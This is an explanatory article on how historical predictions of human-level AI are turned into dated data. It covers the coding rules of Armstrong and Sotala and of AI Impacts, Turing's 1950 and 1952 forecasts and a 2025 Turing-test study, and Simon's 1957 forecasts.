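# Turning historical statements about thinking machines into dated forecasts

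## How a statement becomes a row of data

Since the 1950s, computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have publicly predicted when machines will think as well as people do. Some named a year, but many were less precise. In 1967, for example, Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Researchers collect such statements to study how well people forecast the technology, including whether experts do better than amateurs, whether the expected date keeps moving later, and whether forecasters favour dates just inside their own lifetimes. These comparisons require numerical dates, so researchers have to assign a year to phrases like "within a generation".

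To code a statement, a researcher reads it and fills in a fixed set of fields by a stated rule, producing one row in a dataset. Two sets of coding rules have shaped most of what people say about the history of AI forecasts. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reduced each dated statement to a single year, chosen by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. For the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* (May 2015), the research group AI Impacts went through the statements again and recorded limits on the date. Both sets of rules were meant to date the same milestone, human-level AI, meaning a machine with roughly the cognitive abilities of a person.

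Coding a statement means deciding what it claims, regardless of whether the speaker had good reasons for it. A wild guess is easy to code if it names a year, whereas a careful, heavily qualified judgment may be nearly impossible to code.

### The fields of a forecast

Suppose that in March 1985 a computer scientist named Holm told a newspaper, "If the funding holds up, we'll probably have a machine as clever as a person within thirty years." Remarks like this are common, and a coder would need seven fields to record this one.

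| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Speaker | Holm, computer scientist |
| Date of the statement | March 1985 |
| Milestone | A machine "as clever as a person", taken as human-level AI |
| Time phrase | "Within thirty years" |
| Strength of belief | "Probably" |
| Conditions | Funding holds up |
| Source | Newspaper interview, in the reporter's words |

The table has no forecast year, so the coder has to derive one from the time phrase and the date of the statement. The two obvious candidates are the last year of the period, 2015 (the end-date reading), and the middle year, 2000 (the midpoint reading). The choice matters for the questions above. For example, Armstrong and Sotala set out to test the popular suspicion that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Holm's forecast falls in that window on the midpoint reading, which puts it 15 years out, but not on the end-date reading, which puts it 30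 years out.

The speaker field includes a classification of the speaker. Armstrong and Sotala sorted people into experts, with a background in AI research, software or another relevant field, and non-experts, such as journalists and writers. AI Impacts used four groups: researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine of broad human-like ability), other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. It called its own categories ambiguous. Armstrong had to classify himself, because he had predicted in 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207. *AI timeline prediction data*, his post releasing the data, reports that he counted this as a non-expert prediction and kept it in the dataset, though he no longer stood by the date. A later change of mind does not alter the original forecast, but it may justify a new row with a new date.

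The coder counts every relative phrase, such as "within thirty years", from the date of the statement. If Holm had made her remark in a 1985 lecture and published the lecture in 1987, the thirty years would end in 2015 or 2017, depending on which date the coder entered.

Milestones are harder to code. A few forecasts arrive ready to code, and Armstrong and Sotala's example is the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. They contrast it with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, where the coder has to study the paper to learn what would count as an Omega point. The phrase "human-level AI" is also ambiguous. *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace 2015), a post on the AI Impacts site, lists some of the things people turn out to mean by it: a nearly perfect replica of a human, software that undercuts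 a human worker without resembling one, or a human-like style of thinking that could not replace anybody. Some people mean human-level ability at any price, and others mean at the price of a human. If Holm meant a machine that could hold a clever conversation and the next speaker meant one that could take over any job, their two rows date different events, and a reader can't tell this from the years alone.

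A precise year doesn't make a forecast scorable if its milestone is vague. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched old technology forecasts for ones he could score. He could score a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but not a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, because nobody can tell whether a program that does well only on IQ tests would count.

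Muehlhauser also found that long-range forecasters often don't state how strongly they believe a forecast, and that those who do tend to write "possibly" or "likely". Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, cite an earlier experiment in which people's readings of "likely" ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. If Holm's "probably" could cover the same range, she may have thought AI more likely than not to exist by 2015, or less likely than not.

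A coder can easily drop a condition without noticing. If Holm's row omits "if the funding holds up", it records a stronger claim than she made. Excluding the row loses her view on timing, which the dataset exists to record. Lehner and colleagues, who study political forecasts, extracted only events that were forecast without conditions. Neither Armstrong's published rules nor the definitions AI Impacts used cover conditions, so in both cases the coder must decide how to handle them.

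The source field records how close the coder got to the original words. Muehlhauser (2016), who had helped to commission the main dataset, later looked up many of the originals. He reported that much of the dataset was compiled without access to primary sources, and that he often found later works on this subject differed from the primary sources they cited. People also misremember their old predictions in their own favour, so *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) advises using only the prediction as the author wrote it at the time and ignoring later clarifications.

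### Points, limits and the most likely year

A time phrase can give a point estimate ("about 2045"), an upper limit ("by 2045") or a lower limit ("not before 2045"). An upper limit means the speaker expects the event no later than that year.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let F(t) be the probability, in the forecaster's own opinion, that the milestone has arrived by year t. F never falls as t increases, because anything that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2050. The median date is the year at which F reaches one half, so that arrival before it is as likely as arrival after it (or never). Then:

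- "about 2045" puts the median date near 2045;
- "by 2045" means that F(2045) is above one half, so the median date is 2045 or some earlier year;
- "not before 2045" means that F(2045) is below one half, so the median date is later than 2045.

If "probably" is taken at face value, Holm's remark sets an upper limit on her median date, and is equally consistent with a median of 2015 or 1995. However, speakers do not always mean an upper limit when they phrase a forecast as one. Kurzweil's "by 2029" has that form, but 2029 may well be simply his estimate.

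Even a forecast that names a single year can be ambiguous. "I expect it in 2045" can mean either the median date or the modal date, which is the single year the forecaster thinks most likely. The two are the same if her probabilities are symmetric around a single peak, but opinions about AI seldom have that shape. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists a survey from a 2009 conference on AGI in which the 21 participants put the 10% date at 2020, the 50% date (the median) at 2040 and the 90% date at 2075. In a 2011 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, the corresponding years were 2028, 2050 and 2150. The late tail is much longer than the early one, so the most likely single year usually comes before the median.

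A forecaster's most likely date for AI and her median date can be far apart. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to the 2030s, 15% each to the 2040s, 2050s and 2060s, and the remaining 25% to some later date or to never. Her most likely decade is the 2030s, but her cumulative probability reaches only 45% by the end of the 2040s and passes 50% in the early 2050s. Asked when she expects AI, she could honestly name a year in the 2030s or the 2050s. Someone who gives AI only a 40% chance of ever arriving has no median date, though they may have a most likely one.

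Very few speakers in the main dataset said which of the two they meant. Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), his first post on the data, notes that statements rarely gave a 50% chance by a named year, yet it labels the column of years "median date for human level AGI". In most rows, therefore, "median" is the coder's interpretation of a less definite claim.

### Where the 257 predictions came from

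The dataset began when the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search for predictions about AI. Armstrong and colleagues describe the search as exhaustive, covering the online literature for the years 1950 to 2012. A few years later, however, Muehlhauser read histories of the field and came across several qualifying forecasts that the search had missed.

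Wang and Potter's search yielded 257 predictions, a count that depends on a broad definition. Armstrong and Sotala counted as a prediction anything that constrains what one should expect of the future, and they distinguished four types. Timeline predictions give a time when a milestone will arrive. Scenarios describe what will follow if some condition holds, for instance that cheap and easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment. Plans are claims that a certain method will work, such as scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. The last type, "issues and metastatements", covers claims about the whole field, including philosophical arguments that AI is impossible.

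Armstrong wrote that 95 of the 257 statements "could be construed" as giving timelines for human-level AI, and he stressed the word "construed". The count required judgment because some of the 95 gave ranges, some were surveys of experts, and some dated a different achievement, such as a child-like AI or a superintelligent one. He labelled 62 as expert and 33 as non-expert.

The cut from 257 to 95 also removed every claim that machines will never think, which is a strong forecast but gives no year to record. Armstrong noticed that sceptics in the early decades tended to declare AI impossible, so they are missing from his graph, while more recent sceptics tend to say "in a century or two" and are included. Part of the apparent growth in very long forecasts comes from this change in how sceptics express their doubt.

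### Armstrong's rules

To compare the 95 statements Armstrong reduced each to one number, his estimate of the speaker's median date. He published the procedure, and in full it runs:

- For a range, take the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% likelihood attached, take that year.
- For a collection of expert opinions, take the prediction of the median expert.
- For a date attached to partial AI or to superintelligent AI, where the speaker gave no other estimate, take the date as it stands and correct it in neither direction.
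- For problematic phrases such as "within thirty years" or "during this century", read extracts of the paper and judge whether the phrase is a range or an end-date.
- Never choose a date other than one that the speaker predicted or the midpoint of a range.

The first published version, in the August 2012 post, lacked the rounding, the proviso about other estimates and the final rule. Armstrong called some of his choices "somewhat arbitrary" in that post.

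Only the 50% rule takes a median date directly from the statement; the others approximate one. Rounding down changes the date by at most half a year, as when "between 2030 and 2045" becomes 2037. Taking the midpoint can introduce a much larger error, because it assumes that the speaker's probability lies evenly on both sides of the middle. If participants in the 2009 survey above had given only their range from the 10% date to the 90% date, 2020 to 2075, the midpoint rule would have produced 2047, while the true median was 2040. For the 2011 survey, with its range of 2028 to 2150, the rule would have produced 2089 instead of 2050. The error grows with the late tail, so the rule is least accurate for the speakers who were most careful to admit that AI might take a very long time.

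The median-expert rule turns a survey into one row. A commenter on the August post objected that this loses information and asked whether a survey could instead become many predictions. For example, Muehlhauser reports that in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult-human-level computing systems in 20 years or less, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The median expert falls in the middle group, so the row leaves out the largest group, who expected the longest wait. But recording each response separately would produce 67 rows from a single questionnaire, which would far outnumber the handful of individual statements that survive from the same period. AI Impacts later removed survey summaries from its version.

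Armstrong defended the rule on partial and superintelligent AI on the grounds that the list held few predictions of either, and roughly as many of one as of the other. If the errors are of similar size, they will cancel in an average, but they remain in the individual rows. A prediction of superintelligent AI by 2060 implies human-level AI by 2060 at the latest, so 2060 is an upper limit for the milestone the dataset is meant to date. A prediction of child-like AI in 2040 implies human-level AI in 2040 or later, so 2040 is a lower limit. Armstrong's column shows both as plain estimates.

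He decided the remaining phrases case by case, and Holm's remark shows how much room the rule allows. Her row reads 2015 if the coder takes "within thirty years" as an end-date, and 2000 if he takes it as a range from 1985 to 2015. Both years satisfy the final rule, and a second coder could not tell from the procedure which one the first would have picked. There is still a good argument for deciding this way, because someone who has read the surrounding pages may be able to tell whether the author had a deadline or a period in mind, and a mechanical rule would discard that knowledge. The drawback is that other people cannot repeat the decision.

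Armstrong evidently saw the difficulty, because he released the data both with and without his estimates. He asked readers to use the version without them, set their criteria in advance, and report whether their values were close to his.

### Two limits in place of one year

Three years later AI Impacts took up the invitation in a different form. It made no attempt to guess each speaker's median date and recorded only what the statement implied about it, in two columns:

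- The minimum probable year, or minPY, is the earliest year at which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist.
- The maximum improbable year, or maxIY, is the latest year at which the statement implies that AI is less likely than not to exist.

In the notation above, minPY is the earliest t for which the statement implies that F(t) is above one half, and maxIY is the latest t for which it implies that F(t) is below one half. Since F never falls, the speaker's median date cannot come after minPY or before maxIY. Despite their names, then, the minimum probable year is an upper limit on the median date and the maximum improbable year is a lower limit.

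In AI Impacts' examples, "AI will arrive in about 2045" implies that AI becomes more likely than not in 2045, so maxIY and minPY are both 2045. "AI will not be here by 2080" implies that AI is less likely than not in 2080, so maxIY is 2080. "AI will obviously exist before 3000AD" gives a minPY of 3000.

The last two statements fill only one column each because each sets a limit in only one direction. A speaker who denies that AI will be here by 2080 may think it will come in 2081, or in 2500, or never. She names no year by which she thinks AI is probable, so the coder leaves minPY blank. AI Impacts gave a similar example, in which a speaker disagrees that human-level AI will exist in 2050. The speaker may well think AI improbable in 2065 too, but the coder enters 2050 as maxIY because the statement doesn't mention 2065. Holm's remark has a minPY of 2015 but no maxIY, because nothing in it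 rules out an arrival in 1986.

Two captions for the AI Impacts graphs appear to swap the labels maxIY and minPY. Grace's post defines maxIY as "AI more likely than not after" and minPY as "AI less likely than not before". AI Impacts' *Predictions of Human-Level AI Timelines* (2015), a summary page with the same figure, repeats the caption. The dataset page gives the correct meanings, both in its definitions and in its own caption, which describes minPY as "AI after" and maxIY as "No AI till".

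One weakness of the scheme, which AI Impacts itself described, is that the recorded year depends on what the speaker happened to be talking about. Suppose someone thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020, and an interviewer asks whether there will be AI in 2060. She says yes, and her minPY is recorded as 2060, forty years later than her real opinion. A graph of minPY values therefore shows the latest dates consistent with what people said, and the curve of what they believed lies somewhere to the left.

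### "In about 100 years" and "within about 100 years"

AI Impacts chose two phrases that are hard to code under both sets of rules. One person says that AI will come "in about 100 years", and another says "within about 100 years". If both speak in 2010, the codings are as follows, with some of the earlier phrases for comparison. Where Armstrong's list has no rule for a phrase, the entry is the year that his final rule would allow.

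| Statement made in 2010 | Armstrong's single year | minPY | maxIY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "About 2045" | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| "By 2045" | 2045 (end-date) or 2027 (midpoint) | 2045 | none |
| "Between 2030 and 2050" | 2040 | 2050 | 2030 |
| "Not by 2080" | 2080 | none | 2080 |
| "Before 3000AD" | 3000 (end-date) or 2505 (midpoint) | 3000 | none |
| "In about 100 years" | 2110 | 2110 | 2110 |
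| "Within about 100 years" | 2110 (end-date) or 2060 (midpoint) | 2110 | none |

Under the midpoint reading, Armstrong's rules put the two speakers' forecasts 50 years apart because one said "within" and the other said "in". AI Impacts thought the speakers probably did not mean estimates so far apart, and that seems right. In conversation, "within about 100 years" is often a looser way of saying "in about 100 years", and "about" suggests that the speaker is not setting a deadline. The end-date reading removes the gap, but it treats an upper limit as a best guess. That is unfair to a speaker who chose "within" deliberately, because she expects AI well before the 100 years are up.

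The AI Impacts coding avoids the 50-year jump. It gives both speakers a minPY of 2110 and records the difference between them as a blank in the maxIY column. However, an average or curve based on the minPY column alone mixes points with upper limits, and every upper limit pulls the result later. For example, the column lists the speaker who said "before 3000AD" at 3000, and as AI Impacts observed, it is easy to forget that this was far from the earliest date at which she thought AI more likely than not.

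How far the median date falls before the deadline depends on the strength of belief, a field that neither rulebook uses here. The calculations below assume that a speaker thinks AI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it comes. If she is 90% sure that it will come within 100 years, her median date is about 30 years away. If she is 99% sure, it is about 15 years away, and if she thinks it barely more likely than not, it is nearly the full 100. So the more emphatic the speaker, the earlier her median date. "Obviously" before 3000AD, read as 99% sure, would put it at around 2160. The midpoint reading gives 2505 and minPY gives 3000, however emphatic she was.

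The calculation's constant yearly chance is a crude assumption, and applying it to a real statement would require turning "obviously" into a number. But the calculation does show that the midpoint of "within about 100 years" is only one of many median dates the words allow. AI Impacts wrote that both measures, including its own, could mislead in different circumstances, and it agreed with Armstrong that independent interpretations of the same statements are useful. Across the whole dataset, the medians under the two rulebooks differed by only a few years, much less than the two readings of "within about 100 years" did.

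## Turing, 1950 and 1952: which achievement is being dated

Alan Turing made two well-known forecasts about thinking machines. In 1950 he wrote that machines would reach a certain standard in about fifty years, and in 1952 he said on the radio that something similar would take at least a hundred. Both time phrases are easy to code, but the milestones are harder because both forecasts concern what people now call the Turing test, a name that covers tests of very different difficulty.

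### The forecast of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He later described a version in which a man plays against the machine.

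His forecast was quite specific. He believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers

- with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes)
- to play the game so well that an average interrogator
- would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly
- after five minutes of questioning.

An interrogator who guesses at random is right half the time, and one who is never fooled is always right. At 70%, the interrogator is still usually right, but the machine fools them in three games out of ten. The 70% describes how well the machine plays, not how sure Turing was of his forecast, for which he wrote only "I believe".

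A machine at this level might not have passed Turing's own test. His opening question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with a machine as with a man pretending to be a woman. In his 2004 introduction to the paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland treats that comparison as part of how the test is scored. If men fooled the interrogator in 40% of games, a machine that did so in 30% would fulfil Turing's forecast but fail his test.

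Armstrong and Sotala's paper first mentions Turing's estimate of "a 30% pass rate on Turing test by the year 2000", then on the next page lists "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000" as an example prediction. The shorter version omits the 30%, the five minutes, the average interrogator and the storage capacity. Without them, most readers will think Turing predicted a machine that nobody can tell from a person, which is a much stronger claim than he made.

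Both versions also replace "in about fifty years" with "by", which turns a point estimate into an upper limit. A coder with only the paraphrase could apply the midpoint reading and record 1975, which Turing's sentence does not support.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, which Armstrong and Sotala treated as ready to code, has the same weakness, because someone still has to specify the length of the conversation, the kind of judge and the pass mark.

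Some historians doubt that Turing was forecasting the result of an experiment. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four versions of the game in the 1950 paper and notes that Turing never said how many interrogators a sound test would need. He also points out that, two sentences after the forecast, Turing wrote that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Gonçalves argues that Turing used the 30% figure to express the same expectation in round numbers.

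Turing wrote that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves treats this as rhetoric, but a coder has good reason to take it literally, since Turing named a date, a procedure and a threshold. His remark about how people would speak of machines thinking deserves a separate row, because it has the same year but a different milestone, and an opinion poll would test it better than an imitation game.

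### "At least 100 years"

In January 1952 the BBC broadcast a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Only scripts survive. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who studied them, describes the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Turing thought no machine would have any chance for "at least 100 years" with "no questions barred", a condition Newman had worded. Because Newman supplied part of the milestone, a coder who copied only Turing's words would have a date but no achievement.

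Under AI Impacts' scheme, the 1950 forecast is a point, with both minPY and maxIY at 2000. The 1952 remark is a lower limit, with a maxIY of 2052 and no minPY, because Turing named no year by which he thought success likely. Armstrong's rules assign each statement a single year, 2000 for the first and 2052 for the second. Using 2052 as Turing's best guess is misleading, because it was the earliest date he would entertain.

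If a coder enters "Turing test" as the milestone in both the 1950 and 1952 rows, Turing appears to contradict himself. His probability that the event had happened would have to reach one half by 2000 and still be below one half in 2052, which is impossible because a cumulative probability can't fall. Either he changed his mind within two years or he was dating two different achievements.

There is good evidence that the achievements were different. The published summary of *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), the text of the broadcast, lists several changes to the test. A jury replaces the single interrogator, each jury has to judge "quite a number of times", and the machine passes only if it takes in a "considerable proportion" of the jury. If Newman's phrase also removed the five-minute limit, the jury could keep probing until it found a weakness. A machine that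 survived this would easily meet the 1950 standard, but meeting that standard would not keep a machine from failing badly under the 1952 rules. Someone could therefore sincerely expect the easier achievement in 2000 and the harder one after 2052. Proudfoot goes further and calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the start of this century.

There is some evidence, though, that Turing changed his mind. The 1950 game didn't bar any questions either, and Turing praised it for letting the interrogator raise almost any subject. Standing "any chance" also sounds easier than fooling people 30% of the time. And Proudfoot quotes a BBC producer who met Turing in 1950 and suspected that a hostile reaction to the paper had made Turing "excessively cautious". If the coder records the two milestones in separate rows, both rows are correct whichever explanation is true.

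Later retellings can lose the distinction. According to HowStuffWorks' *How Alan Turing and His Test Became AI Legend*, Turing was confident in 1950 that a machine could win the game "within 50 to 100 years". This looks like a blend of the two statements, and it turns "at least 100 years" into "at most 100 years". The table shows the forecast each wording would produce.

| Wording | Armstrong's single year | minPY | maxIY |
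| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turing in 1950: "in about fifty years" | 2000 | 2000 | 2000 |
| Paraphrase of 1950: "by 2000" | 2000 (end-date) or 1975 (midpoint) | 2000 | none |
| Turing in 1952: "at least 100 years" | 2052 | none | 2052 |
| Popular account: "within 50 to 100 years" of 1950 | 2025 | 2050 | 2000 |

### What would settle each forecast

A test by Jones and Bergen (2025), reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, comes close to the conditions Turing described in 1950. Participants held two five-minute conversations at the same time, one with another person and one with a computer system, and then said which partner was human. When the language model GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions, 56% of the time, ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23%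 of the time, and GPT-4o 21% of the time.

Turing's forecast required interrogators to be right no more than 70% of the time. They were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with its persona, so the 1950 milestone had been reached by March 2025. That is the latest possible date, since an earlier system might have met the standard without being tested. ELIZA fooled interrogators 23% of the time, only seven points short of the 30% Turing's forecast required, which gives some idea of how modest the standard was.

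The persona complicates the result. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) lists Jones and Bergen's counts for GPT-4.5 with and without it, separately for interrogators recruited through the online platform Prolific and for student interrogators at the University of California, San Diego.

| Interrogators | With persona | Without persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prolific | 75.5% (111 of 147) | 42.1% (32 of 76) |
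| Students | 69.2% (74 of 107) | 27.7% (18 of 65) |

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 clears Turing's 30% with one group of interrogators but misses it with the students. The miss could be due to chance, since two more successes among the students would have brought the figure to 30.8%. Still, the split shows that a coder who drops "average interrogator" from the milestone removes a condition that can decide the outcome.

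The persona is an instruction to play a part, which seems closer to what Turing allowed than to what he called cheating. In the 1952 broadcast, as Proudfoot reports, he said the machine was "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". Gonçalves cites a lecture from about 1951 in which Turing described arranging a machine's experiences to produce an intended structure as "a gross form of cheating". Gonçalves concludes that a valid player can't be specially prepared for the game, and that nobody has ever run a practical Turing test. But the lecture was about how the machine learns, while the broadcast was about how it behaves during the game.

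The storage figure could also change the verdict. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even at one binary digit each, they would take up about 400 times the 10⁹ binary digits Turing named. If the figure is part of the milestone, LLaMa's result doesn't count. It is probably better to code the figure as a separate estimate, because it is a claim about how much storage good play requires, and a large machine's success doesn't show whether a smaller one could also succeed. Later in the paper, Turing took the low end of contemporary estimates of the brain's capacity, 10¹⁰ binary digits, and assumed that only a small part of it served the higher kinds of thinking. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game required more than 10⁹.

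The 1952 remark is much harder to settle, because Turing didn't put a number on "considerable proportion" or specify how long the questioning, with "no questions barred", would last. If five minutes of free conversation is enough, his lower limit failed 27 years early. If he meant a long examination by a jury, Jones and Bergen's test leaves the remark undecided. The coder can't resolve this with a better test, because only Turing could supply the missing terms.

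### How far the wording moves a date

Turing's two dates are one man's forecasts, and he may have changed his mind between them. Surveys are a better check on the effect of wording because many people from the same population answer at about the same time.

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, AI researchers answered questions about two milestones for full automation. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is reached when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Adamczewski (2024) sets out the results in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

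| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined forecast, 20% chance | 2031 | 2051 |
| Combined forecast, 50% chance | 2047 | 2110 |
| Combined forecast, 80% chance | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median answer: years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Median answer: chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The 50% dates are 63 years apart and in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it should be possible to build machines for any occupation. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs and everything in them that is hard to hand over, while "task" suggests something small and well defined. The survey doesn't establish the reason, but the logical content of the two definitions can't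 explain a difference this large.

The form of the survey question also affected the answers. When the question was how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 20. When the question was the probability of reaching it within a given number of years, the median was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40. A coder can't know which answer a speaker in 1960 would have given, because nobody asked the speaker either question.

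Anyone who reduces this survey to a single row must first choose a milestone. Adamczewski found that the 2047 figure is far more widely reported than the 2110 one. He recommends combining the two questions, and his own combined analysis of the same survey puts the 50% date at 2073.

Smaller changes in wording don't always have a visible effect. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers about "human-level machine intelligence", defined as machines outperforming the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Their forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060. The definition in a 2016 survey had included every task, yet Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis of that survey put the 50% date at 2058, two years earlier than for the easier milestone. They took this as a sign that opinion was stable.

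But the comparison changes the respondents and the year as well as the wording, so an easier milestone could have hidden a shift towards later dates. When 49 people from the 2016 survey were asked again about the original milestone, their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. This hints at such a shift, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

### Milestones below and above human level

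Fooling three interrogators in ten for five minutes is a much lesser achievement than having roughly the cognitive abilities of a person. In a dataset about human-level AI, Turing's 1950 forecast belongs with the forecasts of partial AI. Armstrong left the dates of such forecasts uncorrected because the list held roughly as many forecasts of superintelligent AI.

Whether the errors cancel depends on the size of the gaps and on which rows a researcher averages. Suppose five of the 95 rows date a partial AI that the speaker expects 30 years before human-level AI, and another five date a superintelligence expected five years after it. Correcting all ten would move the average of the 95 rows later by only 1.3 years, so Armstrong's rule barely distorts that average. But if the five partial forecasts all fall in a group of 15 early statements, with no superintelligence forecasts among them, that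 group's average is ten years too early. A researcher comparing early and late forecasters would then mistake this error for a change in opinion.

Errors also can't cancel out when a researcher judges forecasts one at a time. Armstrong and Sotala compared 15 failed predictions with the rest. If a row listed Turing as predicting human-level AI for 2000, it would count as a failed prediction, even though he never made that claim.

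The AI Impacts scheme treats a date for partial AI as a lower limit on the date of human-level AI, so Turing's 1950 forecast would have a maxIY of 2000 and no minPY. This works only if any machine with human-level abilities could also play the imitation game. Turing considered the objection that a machine might think very differently from a person and give itself away, and he called it "a very strong one". GPT-4.5, for example, did better at the game when it took the persona of a slightly nerdy 19-year-old without "expansive world knowledge", which meant hiding what it knew. If human-level AI could arrive before a machine that wins the game, the coder doesn't know whether to move the date earlier or later.

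The best argument for Armstrong's decision to leave Turing's date unchanged is that correcting it would have required him to estimate the gap between a five-minute imitation and human-level AI. The dataset would then have contained his own forecast under Turing's name. Keeping the original year is reasonable as long as the row also records which achievement it refers to, so that a researcher can exclude the partial and superintelligent milestones and see whether the results change.

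## Simon, 1957 and 1960: conditions and context

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made forecasts in 1957 and 1960 that people still quote as examples of early overconfidence. In 1957 he listed four developments to expect within ten years. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". The deadlines are easy to code, but the rest of the wording is harder because one of the 1957 forecasts is conditional and the 1960 sentence comes from a passage about the jobs people would keep.

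### Four forecasts for the next ten years

Simon gave the 1957 talk on 14 November at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* and described the content as their joint product, so each forecast needs one row with two speakers, not a row for each man. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the list. Within ten years, Simon expected that

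- a computer would be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition";
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or qualitative statements about such programs.

None of the four statements gives a date for human-level AI, though chess looked like a closer substitute for it in 1957 than it does now. Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) quotes a 1983 history according to which the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought that finding the essence of great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human intellect. If they had been right, a machine chess champion would have been close to a thinking machine.

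Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was nowhere near able to do all the work people can do. Simon commented on the match in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997). He and Toshinori Munakata sorted machine tasks into three levels of difficulty and put grandmaster chess near the top of the middle level. They wrote that computers were still far behind people in complex everyday environments.

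The chess forecast doesn't set a lower limit on the date of human-level AI either. Almost nobody can beat the world champion, so a machine could have the abilities of an ordinary person and still lose. Under AI Impacts' scheme, a row for human-level AI would be blank in both columns.

The same is true of the theorem and the music, since most people never produce either, and a program that does may be able to do nothing else. Simon also said in the talk that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that a competent judge had found the result aesthetically interesting. If one judge's opinion were enough to settle the music forecast, it would have come true before Simon made it.

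The psychology forecast is about how psychologists write their theories, so machines could become far more capable without affecting its outcome. Conversable Economist ends the quotation at "qualitative statements", which would let any theory in plain English count. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in a chapter on Simon, give the full phrase, "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

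Simon said in the talk that "in a visible future" the problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This gives a suitable milestone, human-level AI, but no year. Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant, though he thinks the remark sounds optimistic about the next few decades. The mathematician Richard Bellman complained at the time that it was irresponsible to talk of machines that think, learn and create without defining the terms, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein.

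Simon did not apply the ten years from the list to this remark, so a coder should not either. The chess forecast should not be used in its place. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue of failed forecasts, lists the chess forecast under "AGI", so a reader who filters by that category gets a date that applies only to chess.

### What to do with "unless"

The chess forecast has an explicit condition. A coder can drop the condition, drop the row, or keep the condition in its own field. Each choice gives a different record of what might have happened by 1967.

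| Situation in 1967 | Condition dropped | Row dropped | Condition kept as a field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers may compete, and one is champion | Correct | No record | Correct |
| Computers may compete, and none is champion | Wrong | No record | Wrong |
| The rules bar computers | Wrong | No record | No verdict |

The second situation occurred. In 1967 a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT entered tournaments against people in Massachusetts and played like a modest club player. Nobody was keeping a stronger machine out of the championship, so dropping the condition happens to give the right verdict. But a coder who handles a condition according to the outcome is no longer recording what the statement said. Dropping the whole row would discard one of the few early forecasts with a checkable milestone. Keeping a field for the condition adds one column and gives the right answer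 in every line of the table.

The field also lets a researcher distinguish between two situations that both end in "no verdict". Holm, the invented computer scientist, made a forecast that depended on funding. If her funding had collapsed in 1990, her condition would never have been met, and nobody could say whether she was right about 2015.

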